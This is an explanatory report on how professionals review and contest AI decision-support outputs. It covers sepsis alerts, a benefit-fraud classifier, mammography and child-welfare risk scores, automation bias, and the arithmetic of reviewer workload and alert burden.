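# Contestability and Workload in AI Decision Support for High-Stakes Professional Work

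## AI decision support and the ability to contest it

AI decision support is software that gives a trained person a score, flag, draft or recommendation about a case, while that person formally makes the decision. Hospitals use it to warn of dangerous infections, welfare agencies to pick out suspicious claims, and law firms to sort documents in litigation. The professional is the trained person who makes or signs the decision. The affected person is the patient, claimant, suspect or applicant the decision concerns, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an AI output, or a decision based on it, and to get it changed when the challenge is right. A complaints form that never changes an outcome therefore does not make a decision contestable.

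### From data to decision

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and because early treatment matters, many hospitals run software that looks for signs of it in patients' records. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic, uses 66 features of a patient's record to calculate a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a higher score means a higher risk, but it is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold that each health system chooses for itself.

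People make many of the decisions behind an alert before any clinician sees it. The hospitals in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. On the developer's advice, the researchers excluded first-hour scores for patients whose blood count had not yet come back, because those scores varied too much. A score calculated with missing data is on the same scale as any other, so a nurse who sees only the number cannot tell that data were missing.

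How a prediction is displayed also matters. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* contrasts pop-up windows, which clinicians must acknowledge before continuing, with dashboard scores, which they have to check themselves. Pop-ups can prompt quick action but tire people out if the alert threshold is too low, while dashboards don't interrupt anyone but are easy to overlook. Much depends on the alert burden, which is the number of alerts staff must handle for each correct one.

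*Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a ward routine for responding to an alert that applies fixed rules, without machine learning, to temperature, heart rate and blood values. The alert goes to the assigned nurse, who informs the physician. The physician reviews the patient's records and completes a form, choosing "yes" under "Sepsis Ruled Out" to reject the suspicion or "no" to confirm it, and orders urgent treatment if needed. Even a correct alert doesn't help the patient if one of these steps is not completed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, suggests that the main bottleneck in the field may now be the steps between alert and treatment rather than the prediction itself.

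The second example comes from Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the benefit Universal Credit. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance. DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses these requests for risk before payment. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the department trained it on data about past fraudulent claims, and requests that score above a threshold go to staff. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) reports that the department pauses payment while a person reviews the claim, then pays it or investigates further, and feeds the outcome back into the model as new data. A caseworker's mistake can therefore end up in the model's training data.

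Unlike the physician, the caseworker sees no risk score and is not told that the model made the referral, according to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025). The department also mixes in referrals from a control group, so that a referral alone does not mark a claim as suspect. If staff refuse an advance, the claimant may ask again, and the refusal does not automatically cause the underlying Universal Credit claim to fail.

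The harm can also begin before the professional makes a decision. A sepsis alert doesn't affect the patient until someone acts on it, whereas the fraud flag delays payment immediately, so the claimant waits even if the caseworker then decides correctly. The delay also affects some age groups more than others. The department's own analysis, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to prove correct.

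### Where support shades into automation

Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person's decision, whereas under decision support a person decides what to do with it. Some deployers combine the two through deferral, a rule that sends some cases to a person and leaves the rest mainly to the AI.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that the line between decision support and automated decision-making is as clear in practice as it is on paper. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS points out that a recommendation is already the product of several automated steps, including the choice of which data count. If a professional accepts it mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.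 Its example is a risk tool that police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects by their likelihood of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. Where people rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the process is automated and build their safeguards accordingly.

Near-constant agreement does not by itself show whether a professional is checking a system's recommendations. Suppose the system is right in 95 cases out of 100. A professional who checks every case flawlessly will agree with it 95 times, while one who approves everything will agree 100 times. The review is useful only in the five cases where the system is wrong, and judging whether the professional caught those errors requires knowing independently which recommendations were wrong.

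Formal responsibility still matters because others will blame the person who signs. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes someone who is blamed for a system they had little control over. Deployers can fail in a related way through performative compliance, which means meeting an oversight rule on paper without the review, authority or correction the rule was meant to secure.

### What contestability means, and what it does not

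In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who were designing a machine-learning tool to assess and train psychotherapists, proposed contestability as a design goal. They saw that managers might use the tool to grade therapists crudely, harming both therapists and patients. To prevent this, they recommended introducing the system in stages with expert users, letting those users trace a prediction back to what produced it, and letting them ask questions and record disagreements.

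Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, extended this argument to the professions in general, with lawyers' document-sorting software as their main case. A version under the same title by Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) applied it to clinical tools. Specialists could inspect the rules that engineers wrote for older expert systems, but predictive systems derive their rules from data, often in a form nobody can read, and may treat the same person differently from one month to the next. The three researchers worry that if professionals can only accept or reject such a system's output, its developers' standards may replace their own.

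Transparency is usually the first answer proposed for making AI decision support contestable. It means disclosing that a system exists, how it works and what data it holds. Explanation is narrower and covers why the system produced a particular output. Neither gives anyone the power to change the system or its output. Kluttz and colleagues object that explanation-based approaches leave challenges to exception procedures and appeals outside the system. They argue that professionals should be able to question and correct a prediction inside the tool while working on the case. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, argue that explanation and contestability depend on each other, because a challenge without an explanation is arbitrary and "without contestability, explanations remain passive information".

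American medical-device law offers a partial precedent. Kluttz and colleagues note that it exempts certain clinical software on condition that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. That seems a better test of "support" than who signs the form. It is less clear how to build tools that meet this test well, and Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design a research agenda with no settled techniques.

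In 2022 Alfrink and colleagues extended contestability to the people affected by decisions and to the whole life of a system, including its design. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that this is too broad, because the evidence that justifies using a model on a whole population may be quite different from what one rejected applicant needs. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The distinction between justifying a model and meeting an individual's needs is useful, but a definition limited to information is too narrow for decision support, because a physician who can see that an alert is wrong still needs the power to disregard it.

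Contestability is most easily confused with recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a different result next time. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan had her income been $5,000 higher. She could seek recourse by earning more and applying again, or contest the decision by showing that her income was in fact higher and the bank had recorded it wrongly. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), recourse presumes that the decision is valid, while contestability starts from the possibility that it is mistaken. This difference changes the person's relationship with the institution. Recourse is cooperative, as Huang and Grote observe, while contesting is adversarial, since the institution may prefer that nobody find the error.

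Seeking recourse and challenging a decision require different facts. Advice on recourse, or how to get a better result next time, has to concern things a person can change, such as savings or work experience, while a complaint of discrimination typically concerns race, sex or age, which the person cannot easily change. A deployer that gives only advice on recourse may therefore leave the affected person with nothing they can use to challenge the decision.

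Freiesleben and colleagues also define what makes a decision wrong. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. The lender cannot observe *y*. At best, it can approve whenever *p(x)*, the probability of repayment given her true features *x*, exceeds a threshold *τ* it chooses. In practice, it approves when *p̂(x̃)* exceeds *τ*, where *x̃* is the record it holds and *p̂* is the model's estimate. The decision can therefore fail because the record is wrong or because the estimate is wrong. It can also fail when both are accurate but the applicant is an exception, a risk the lender accepted when it set *τ*.

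The evidence needed to contest an AI system's output depends on how the system failed. If the record is wrong, the evidence is a corrected entry. If the estimate is in doubt, the evidence is disagreement about the person among equally well-supported models. If the case is an exception, the evidence is a fact the model did not use that overrides its prediction. Professionals are most useful in these exceptional cases. For example, a physician may know that yesterday's operation explains a patient's racing heart, and a caseworker may have a letter that explains an odd address.

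Contesting a decision is more complicated when a professional makes it with AI advice, which is why Huang and Grote limit their analysis to fully automated decisions. The affected person must find out both whether the AI's recommendation was sound and how the professional used it, since people can misuse good advice and compensate for bad advice.

### The two contesters and what they need

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses "contestability" for experts who query and correct a tool, and "contestation" for people who appeal against a decision about themselves. One word can serve for both as long as it is clear whether the person is using the tool or is the subject of the decision.

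The professional using the system can object from inside the organisation before the decision is made. She can override the recommendation in a single case or escalate the disagreement to someone with the authority to settle it. Someone also needs stop authority, the power to halt the system's use altogether, if it seems to be failing across many cases. The person affected by the decision objects from outside the organisation, usually after the decision has taken effect, and their legal rights to a review vary by country and type of decision.

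Reviewing a decision and contesting it both take time. The amount depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. If a claimant's appeal succeeds only after their rent was due, it corrects the decision but does not undo all of its effects.

They also need information. The DWP sensibly keeps caseworkers from deferring to the fraud flag's score by hiding it, but a caseworker who does not know that a model made the referral cannot report that the model keeps making the same mistake. Claimants may know still less. The department is now testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that some of its criteria will stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Publishing them would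 help fraudsters, but an honest claimant who cannot see them has to guess what to rebut. In Houston, twelve teachers and their union won in court largely on this ground. Lyons and colleagues recount that the school district had used a statistical score to end teachers' contracts and that the company behind it would not release the workings.

A professional who has the information to question an AI recommendation but no authority to reject it ends up approving it anyway. The EDPS reports that job-centre advisers in Poland could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The person affected by a decision has no authority over it, so whoever hears the appeal must be able to change it.

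Finally, people who contest a decision need a response. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues cite, social-media users who appealed the removal of their posts complained that they got no reply or no resolution, and some others did not appeal because they expected none. Professionals have similar reason to give up when their overrides get no response and the same bad alert returns the next day. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. A deployer that will not start a review without enough evidence to overturn the decision makes contesting it nearly impossible, because the deployer holds most of the records that would prove the error.

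### When nobody objects

People can contest an AI recommendation only if they notice a reason to object. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to do nothing when the system raises no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. Experiments have found it even in experienced specialists. People also make the opposite error and reject good advice without good reason. For example, a physician who has dismissed twenty false alarms may also dismiss the next one when it is correct. Correcting one error can worsen the other, since staff who are told only to disagree more often will also reject more sound recommendations.

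Either fault can lead to a bad decision, but automation bias is more likely to leave no trace. A silent error is a wrong AI output, or a failure to flag something, that enters the decision without an alarm, an override or a complaint. If the score of a patient with sepsis stays below the alert threshold, the physician gets no alert to override, and the patient may never learn that a score existed. Counting complaints will not reveal such cases, but a deployer can measure whether reviewers catch errors by placing seeded cases (test cases with a known answer) among the normal work.

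## How a wrong recommendation gets past the professional

A silent error occurs when the system gives a wrong recommendation and the professional accepts it. The number of silent errors depends on how often the system is wrong and how often the professional accepts its mistakes.

### Agreement and silent errors

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the professional either accepts or rejects it, so each case has one of four outcomes. Silence from the system also counts as a recommendation. Let *N* be the number of cases and *q* the share of recommendations that are wrong. The professional accepts a share *a_r* of the right recommendations and a share *a_w* of the wrong ones.

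The agreement rate is *(1 − q)a_r + q·a_w*, and the number of silent errors is *N·q·a_w*. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations (*N*), of which 5% are wrong (*q*). A careful reviewer reads the cases and accepts 98% of the right recommendations (*a_r*) and 40% of the wrong ones (*a_w*). A second reviewer reads nothing and overrides 5% of cases at random.

| Recommendation | Professional | Outcome | Number of cases | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
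|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Sound decision | N(1 − q)a_r | 9,310 | 9,025 |
| Right | Rejects | Needless override | N(1 − q)(1 − a_r) | 190 | 475 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Silent error | N·q·a_w | 200 | 475 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Caught error | N·q(1 − a_w) | 300 | 25 |

The careful reviewer agrees with the system 95.1% of the time and the random reviewer 95% of the time. A manager comparing those rates would see no reason to investigate, even though the random reviewer lets through more than twice as many errors.

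The random reviewer is also worse than no reviewer at all. Approving everything would leave 500 wrong decisions. If rejecting a recommendation means choosing the opposite, the random reviewer leaves 950, because he accepts 475 bad recommendations and overturns 475 good ones. The careful reviewer leaves 390. If both kinds of mistake count equally, review improves decisions only when it corrects more wrong recommendations than it overturns right ones, which happens when *q(1 − a_w)* is greater than *(1 − q)(1 − a_r)*. With 5% of recommendations wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors can overturn at most about 3% of the right recommendations before her review does more harm than good. In practice the two mistakes are rarely equally serious, and a more suspicious reviewer may be better where a missed error is much worse than a needless override.

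Because so few recommendations are wrong, even a large change in *a_w* has little effect on the agreement rate. If the careful reviewer began accepting 80% of wrong recommendations, silent errors would double to 400, but agreement would rise by only two points, to 97.1%. A flawless reviewer and one who caught none of the 500 errors but overturned 500 good recommendations would both agree 95% of the time. A deployer can tell these two reviewers apart only by estimating *a_w*, with seeded cases or an independent audit.

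### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Halving the system's error rate to 2.5% would halve the number of silent errors, provided reviewers stayed as alert as before. If *a_w* rose from 40% to 80% at the same time, the number would return to 200. Research on visual search gives some reason to expect *a_w* to rise. When people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

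People who seldom find anything seem to miss more targets because they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

It is partly rational to want stronger evidence before overriding a system that is rarely wrong. Suppose a reviewer notices a discrepancy that is ten times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. If 20% of recommendations are wrong, the discrepancy raises the odds of an error from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. If only 5% are wrong, it raises the odds from 1:19 to 10:19, or about 34%. A reviewer who overrides whenever an error is more likely than not would override in the first case and accept the recommendation in the second, on the same evidence. But where a missed error could kill someone, a 34% chance of error is ample reason to look further.

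Stopping early is harder to defend, because the reviewer never sees the discrepancy. Time pressure presumably makes it worse.

Her own experience may also mislead her about how often the system fails. The careful reviewer in the example meets 500 errors and notices 300, so the system seems to her to be wrong 3% of the time. If she relaxed until she caught only 100, it would seem to be wrong 1% of the time, which would look like a good reason to relax further. Feedback on the errors she accepted would correct her estimate, but by definition nobody has reported those errors.

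The strength of the prevalence effect outside image reading is less certain. An error in a benefit referral or a draft contract can take many forms, unlike a weapon in a bag, which has a recognisable shape.

### When the system raises no alert

Automation bias covers both following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem the system did not flag. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call these commission and omission errors. Their example of an omission error is airline pilots who rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves.

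A system's silence can mislead a professional as badly as a false alarm, though false alarms get more attention, probably because they annoy people. A professional can check a flag by examining a specific finding, often at a marked spot. To check that the system was right to flag nothing, she has to search the whole image or file again, which is the work the system was supposed to save her. Silence is also usually right, so relying on it seldom has visible consequences.

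*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment published in *Radiology* in July, compared the two kinds of error directly. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, each read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial system that marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases the system had got wrong. The set contained 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms, along with 26 cancers it had marked correctly and six normal cases it had correctly left unmarked.

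On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. In the notation above, *a_w* for these cases was about 61%. Not all of that is automation bias, because readers working alone also missed 29% of these cancers. The 32-point drop in sensitivity is a better measure of the effect of the AI's misses.

The false alarms had no comparable effect. Median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three prompts. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

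The order of the sessions could also explain both results. All ten readers worked unaided first and with AI second, and they may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. They would then have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. The eye-tracking data offer some evidence against this explanation. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' gaze changed only in cases where the AI was wrong, whereas a general change of habit should have appeared in all cases.

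The changes in gaze were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. A 6% drop in the fixation rate probably does not account for the whole loss of sensitivity. Some readers may well have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

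The 39% figure is not an estimate of what happens in a clinic. Each of the 14 missed cancers changes a reader's score by seven percentage points. Hall reports that the researchers also acknowledge testing only one vendor's software, including few cases in which the AI correctly flagged nothing, and using readers with little experience of working with AI. Two thirds of the women in the set had cancer, whereas the great majority of women in routine screening are healthy. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The real effect could be larger, because errors are rarer in practice and readers have more reason to trust the system. It could also be smaller, because readers who use one system every day may learn what it tends to miss.

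An earlier mammography study in *Radiology*, reported by Imaging Technology News (2023), also found that incorrect AI advice impaired readers at every level of expertise. But *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that, overall, readers separated cancers from healthy cases better with AI than without. It used 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. The trade site DOTmed quotes Gommers on that study as saying that readers seemed to adjust to the AI's level of suspicion. Low scores appeared to reassure them and let them move faster through normal cases. That reassurance can also lead readers to miss a cancer when the AI wrongly gives it a low score.

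If the system marked regions at a lower score, it would find more cancers but also produce more prompts. Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. They add that the number of prompts should not rise, because cases with more prompts took longer to read, with a median of 34 seconds for cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds for cases with none. Reducing missed cancers without adding prompts requires a more accurate model.

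### Growing agreement in a hospital system

Hospitals have far more cases than reading tests but, unlike the tests, usually have no answer key to check them against. This limits what even a very large field study can establish about review.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans at a large academic health system where doctors suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The health system introduced an AI tool site by site from August 2019, and about 63,000 of the scans were taken after it arrived. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious region. When it detects none, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker.

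Radiologists and software agreed on 96.7% of scans. Both found no clot in 87.8% of scans and both found one in 8.9%. Radiologists accepted 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The 97% could reflect a good tool and a fairly uncommon condition, or radiologists relying on the grey marker, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of its negative results throughout.

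Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from patient outcomes that the alerts were usually right. They may have developed automation bias and stopped examining the alerts critically. Or hospitals may have given them an incentive to agree whether or not there is a clot, since agreeing with an alert leaves a radiologist less exposed to blame for missing one.

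The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart because they do not know which alerts were right. In a hypothetical example, radiologists see 1,000 alerts a year, of which 100 are wrong. In the first year they reject 90 of the wrong alerts and 210 of the right ones, a rejection rate of 30%. In the second year they reject only 120, and the rate falls to 12% under either explanation. If they have learned, they might reject 90 wrong alerts and 30 right ones, which leaves ten silent errors, as before. If they have become deferential, they might reject ten wrong alerts and 110 right ones, which raises silent errors to 90.

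The study's other measures don't settle the question. Patient mortality was roughly unchanged after the rollout, but deaths are a very coarse measure of disagreements that affect a few scans in a hundred. When a radiologist had rejected an alert and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and AI both found no clot in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. Some of the clots in the 31% may have formed after the first scan, so these cases don't show that radiologists should have accepted the alerts. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and doctors do not choose patients for one at random.

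The software recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over an alert's key image before signing the report. The quarter of radiologists who did this least, for about 8% of alerts, accepted 81% of the positive results, as did the quarter who did it most, for about 45% of alerts. The second-highest quarter, at 26%, accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the lowest quarter bypasses the alerts and relies on its own reading, while the highest quarter examines them closely and finds reasons to reject some. Cursor movements are weak evidence of attention, since a radiologist can study the scan without touching the alert. Still, these two groups may be working quite differently despite having the same agreement rate, like the two reviewers in the table.

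### Professionals who departed from wrong scores

Professionals do not always follow a wrong recommendation. The best-known evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should be investigated. From August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20, which software calculated from administrative records. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home reached 18, the case was labeled "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

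The county later discovered that live database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score on the screen with the score the software should have produced.

When a case had the mandatory label, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time, but only 57% of the time when the label was a mistake. They did even better when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation and around 30% of the others. These investigations appear to have been worthwhile, because social workers accepted more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that band.

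The workers had evidence besides the score. They had heard the call or read its details, and they could open the records system, which still held the correct history when the score no longer reflected it. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. When a tool relies on a wrong record, a person who can see the correct one is well placed to notice the error. A mammography reader mostly looks at the same image as the AI and has no second file that would contradict it.

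There are two reasons for caution. First, a "wrong" score here means one that differs from the correctly calculated score, but the correct score may also have been a poor guide to the child's safety. Second, the fault did not affect cases at random, so the affected cases may have differed from the others in ways the workers could see.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a follow-up also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared cases with the same correctly calculated score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated cases as for correctly scored ones. Workers who were simply correcting for the fault would have treated the two groups alike, so something else about the underestimated calls probably worried them. The follow-up also found a slight tendency towards automation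 bias. A mistaken mandatory label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although the estimate was imprecise and did not meet the study's own threshold for statistical significance. This is compatible with the earlier result, because workers may have trusted a mistaken label less than a correct one and still have been more likely to investigate than if they had seen no label.

A professional's experience may affect whether they catch a wrong recommendation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than senior workers' did. Closer agreement is not necessarily worse, but it raises the question of how people who have never worked without a score learn to doubt one.

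Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, largely disregarded the risk scores they were shown. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly given some teams access to a score of 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the report and reached an initial view.

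The caseworkers changed their decision because of a high score only twice, both times in favour of investigating. They considered mid-range scores useless. When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for faults in the tool, saying that it gave too much weight to old records or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One caseworker said a surprising score "doesn't really actually change my mind". Nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that matched their view.

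Caseworkers examined the tool's weaknesses only when it disagreed with them. This is hardly automation bias, but it isn't careful review either, because they could accept a wrong score that matched their own mistake and dismiss a correct score that contradicted it. The transcripts don't show how often either happened. Some dismissals were surely reasonable, because the score left out everything in the current report, and even among children with the maximum score, only 35% were later removed from home.

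Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between score and decision, but their estimate is imprecise (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04). A score ten points higher might have cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or raised them by nearly 80%. The recordings also come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

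The type of task may explain part of the contrast with radiology. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where the answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. No one can tell from a file whether a child will be in foster care in two years, so a forecast is easier to dispute than a mark on a scan, but also harder to show wrong in a single case.

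Resisting a score can do harm when the score is informative. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Some of that reduction may have occurred only because children in foster care were no longer at home. If the rest is real, a team that explains away every unwelcome score leaves some children in danger whom the score would have helped it find.

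## How much time and attention each case gets

A reviewer who would catch an error in six minutes may miss it if she has only two. How long she gets depends on how many recommendations there are, how long a proper check takes and how many reviewers there are. A deployer can usually estimate all three before switching the system on.

### A budget for review

Suppose a system makes 1,200 recommendations a day, and a reviewer needs six minutes to check one properly by opening the file and comparing the recommendation with the evidence. Checking them all takes 7,200 minutes, but eight reviewers with 360 usable minutes each have only 2,880. They can spend 2.4 minutes on every case, or check 480 cases properly and leave the other 720 unchecked. Checking every case properly would take 20 reviewers.

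In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes this limit as *V × L ≤ C*, where *V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs and *C* is the reviewer time available. In the example, reviewers have only 40% of the time they need. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how quickly reviewers begin to miss errors once the work exceeds the limit.

Whether the eight reviewers should check every case briefly or fewer cases properly depends on how many errors a short check catches. Suppose 5% of the day's 1,200 recommendations, or 60, are wrong, and a six-minute check catches 60% of errors. If the reviewers properly check 480 randomly chosen cases, they will see about 24 errors and catch about 14. Lasting 2.4 minutes each, checks of all 1,200 cases will catch more only if they find over 24% of errors. That is plausible when the errors are obvious, such as a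 letter addressed to the wrong person. It is unlikely when opening the file and finding the right page takes two minutes, because the reviewer then has only 24 seconds to think.

Research on patent examiners provides some evidence that less time means weaker review. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they got for each application. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Inexperience can hardly explain this, since promoted examiners have more experience than before. The research did not cover AI recommendations, but reviewing them may have the same weakness, because refusing a patent application presumably takes more work than granting it, just as overriding a recommendation often takes more work than clicking to accept it.

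Hiring more reviewers gives limited relief if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. This applies mainly to institutions that anyone can send work to, such as courts and patent offices. A hospital has more control over its caseload and can plan its staffing around it.

### How rare conditions produce false alerts

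The deployer of an alert system partly controls the workload by setting the alert threshold. If 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of them. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. Staff get 114 alerts, of which about one in seven is correct. Most alerts are false even though the model is right about most patients, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1.

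The alert burden is *1 + (1 − π)(1 − sp) / (π·se)*, where *π* is the prevalence, *se* the sensitivity and *sp* the specificity. On a ward where 10% of patients had sepsis, the same model would produce only about two alerts for each correct one. A vendor's figure from a hospital where sepsis is more common may therefore greatly understate the alert burden at other hospitals.

A lower threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms. The middle row below shows the model just described, and the other two use invented but plausible values for the same 1,000 patients.

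| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed patients | Alerts per correct alert | Staff time at 10 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 2 | 11.9 | 35.7 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 7.1 | 19.0 hours |
| High | 60% | 96% | 12 | 39 | 8 | 4.3 | 8.5 hours |

The average burden understates the work added by lowering the threshold. Moving from the middle to the low threshold finds two more patients but adds 100 alerts, so each additional patient requires 50 more alerts, or more than eight hours of staff time. That may well be worthwhile for a disease that kills quickly, if the ward has enough staff time. If it doesn't, nurses will hurry through all the alerts, and the low threshold could find fewer patients in practice than the middle one.

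### Why queues lengthen suddenly

Urgent cases can be left waiting even when the daily budget has enough time for every case, because cases don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time (Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed service times). If the work takes up a share *ρ* of her time, a case waits on average *ρ/(1 − ρ)* times the length of an average check before she starts it. The average wait is therefore four checks at 80% load, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%.

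The rise is steep because a busy reviewer recovers slowly from a backlog. She cannot save idle time for later, and she can work through the backlog only when new cases leave her time. Clearing 30 minutes of accumulated work takes her two and a half hours on average at 80% load and ten hours at 95%.

Such delays can use up all the benefit of an early warning. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before the onset of sepsis at one health system and 10.3 hours at another. If each check takes ten minutes, the average wait is 40 minutes at 80% load but over three hours at 95%. After three hours, many correctly flagged patients at the first health system would already have sepsis. Cases would wait less if several reviewers shared one queue, but delays would still rise steeply near full load.

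Sepsis alerts are also concentrated soon after admission. At Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours after admission reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% after that, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A department staffed for the average hour may therefore be overwhelmed when many patients arrive together.

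When load exceeds 100%, the queue in the model grows without limit. This rarely happens in real offices, because reviewers under pressure shorten their checks. A short queue is therefore poor evidence that there are enough reviewers.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model became the standard example of a burdensome alert after researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, where it sent alerts on almost one patient in five. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that an alerted patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. Clinicians would therefore need to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model also missed two thirds of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, and it flagged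 only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

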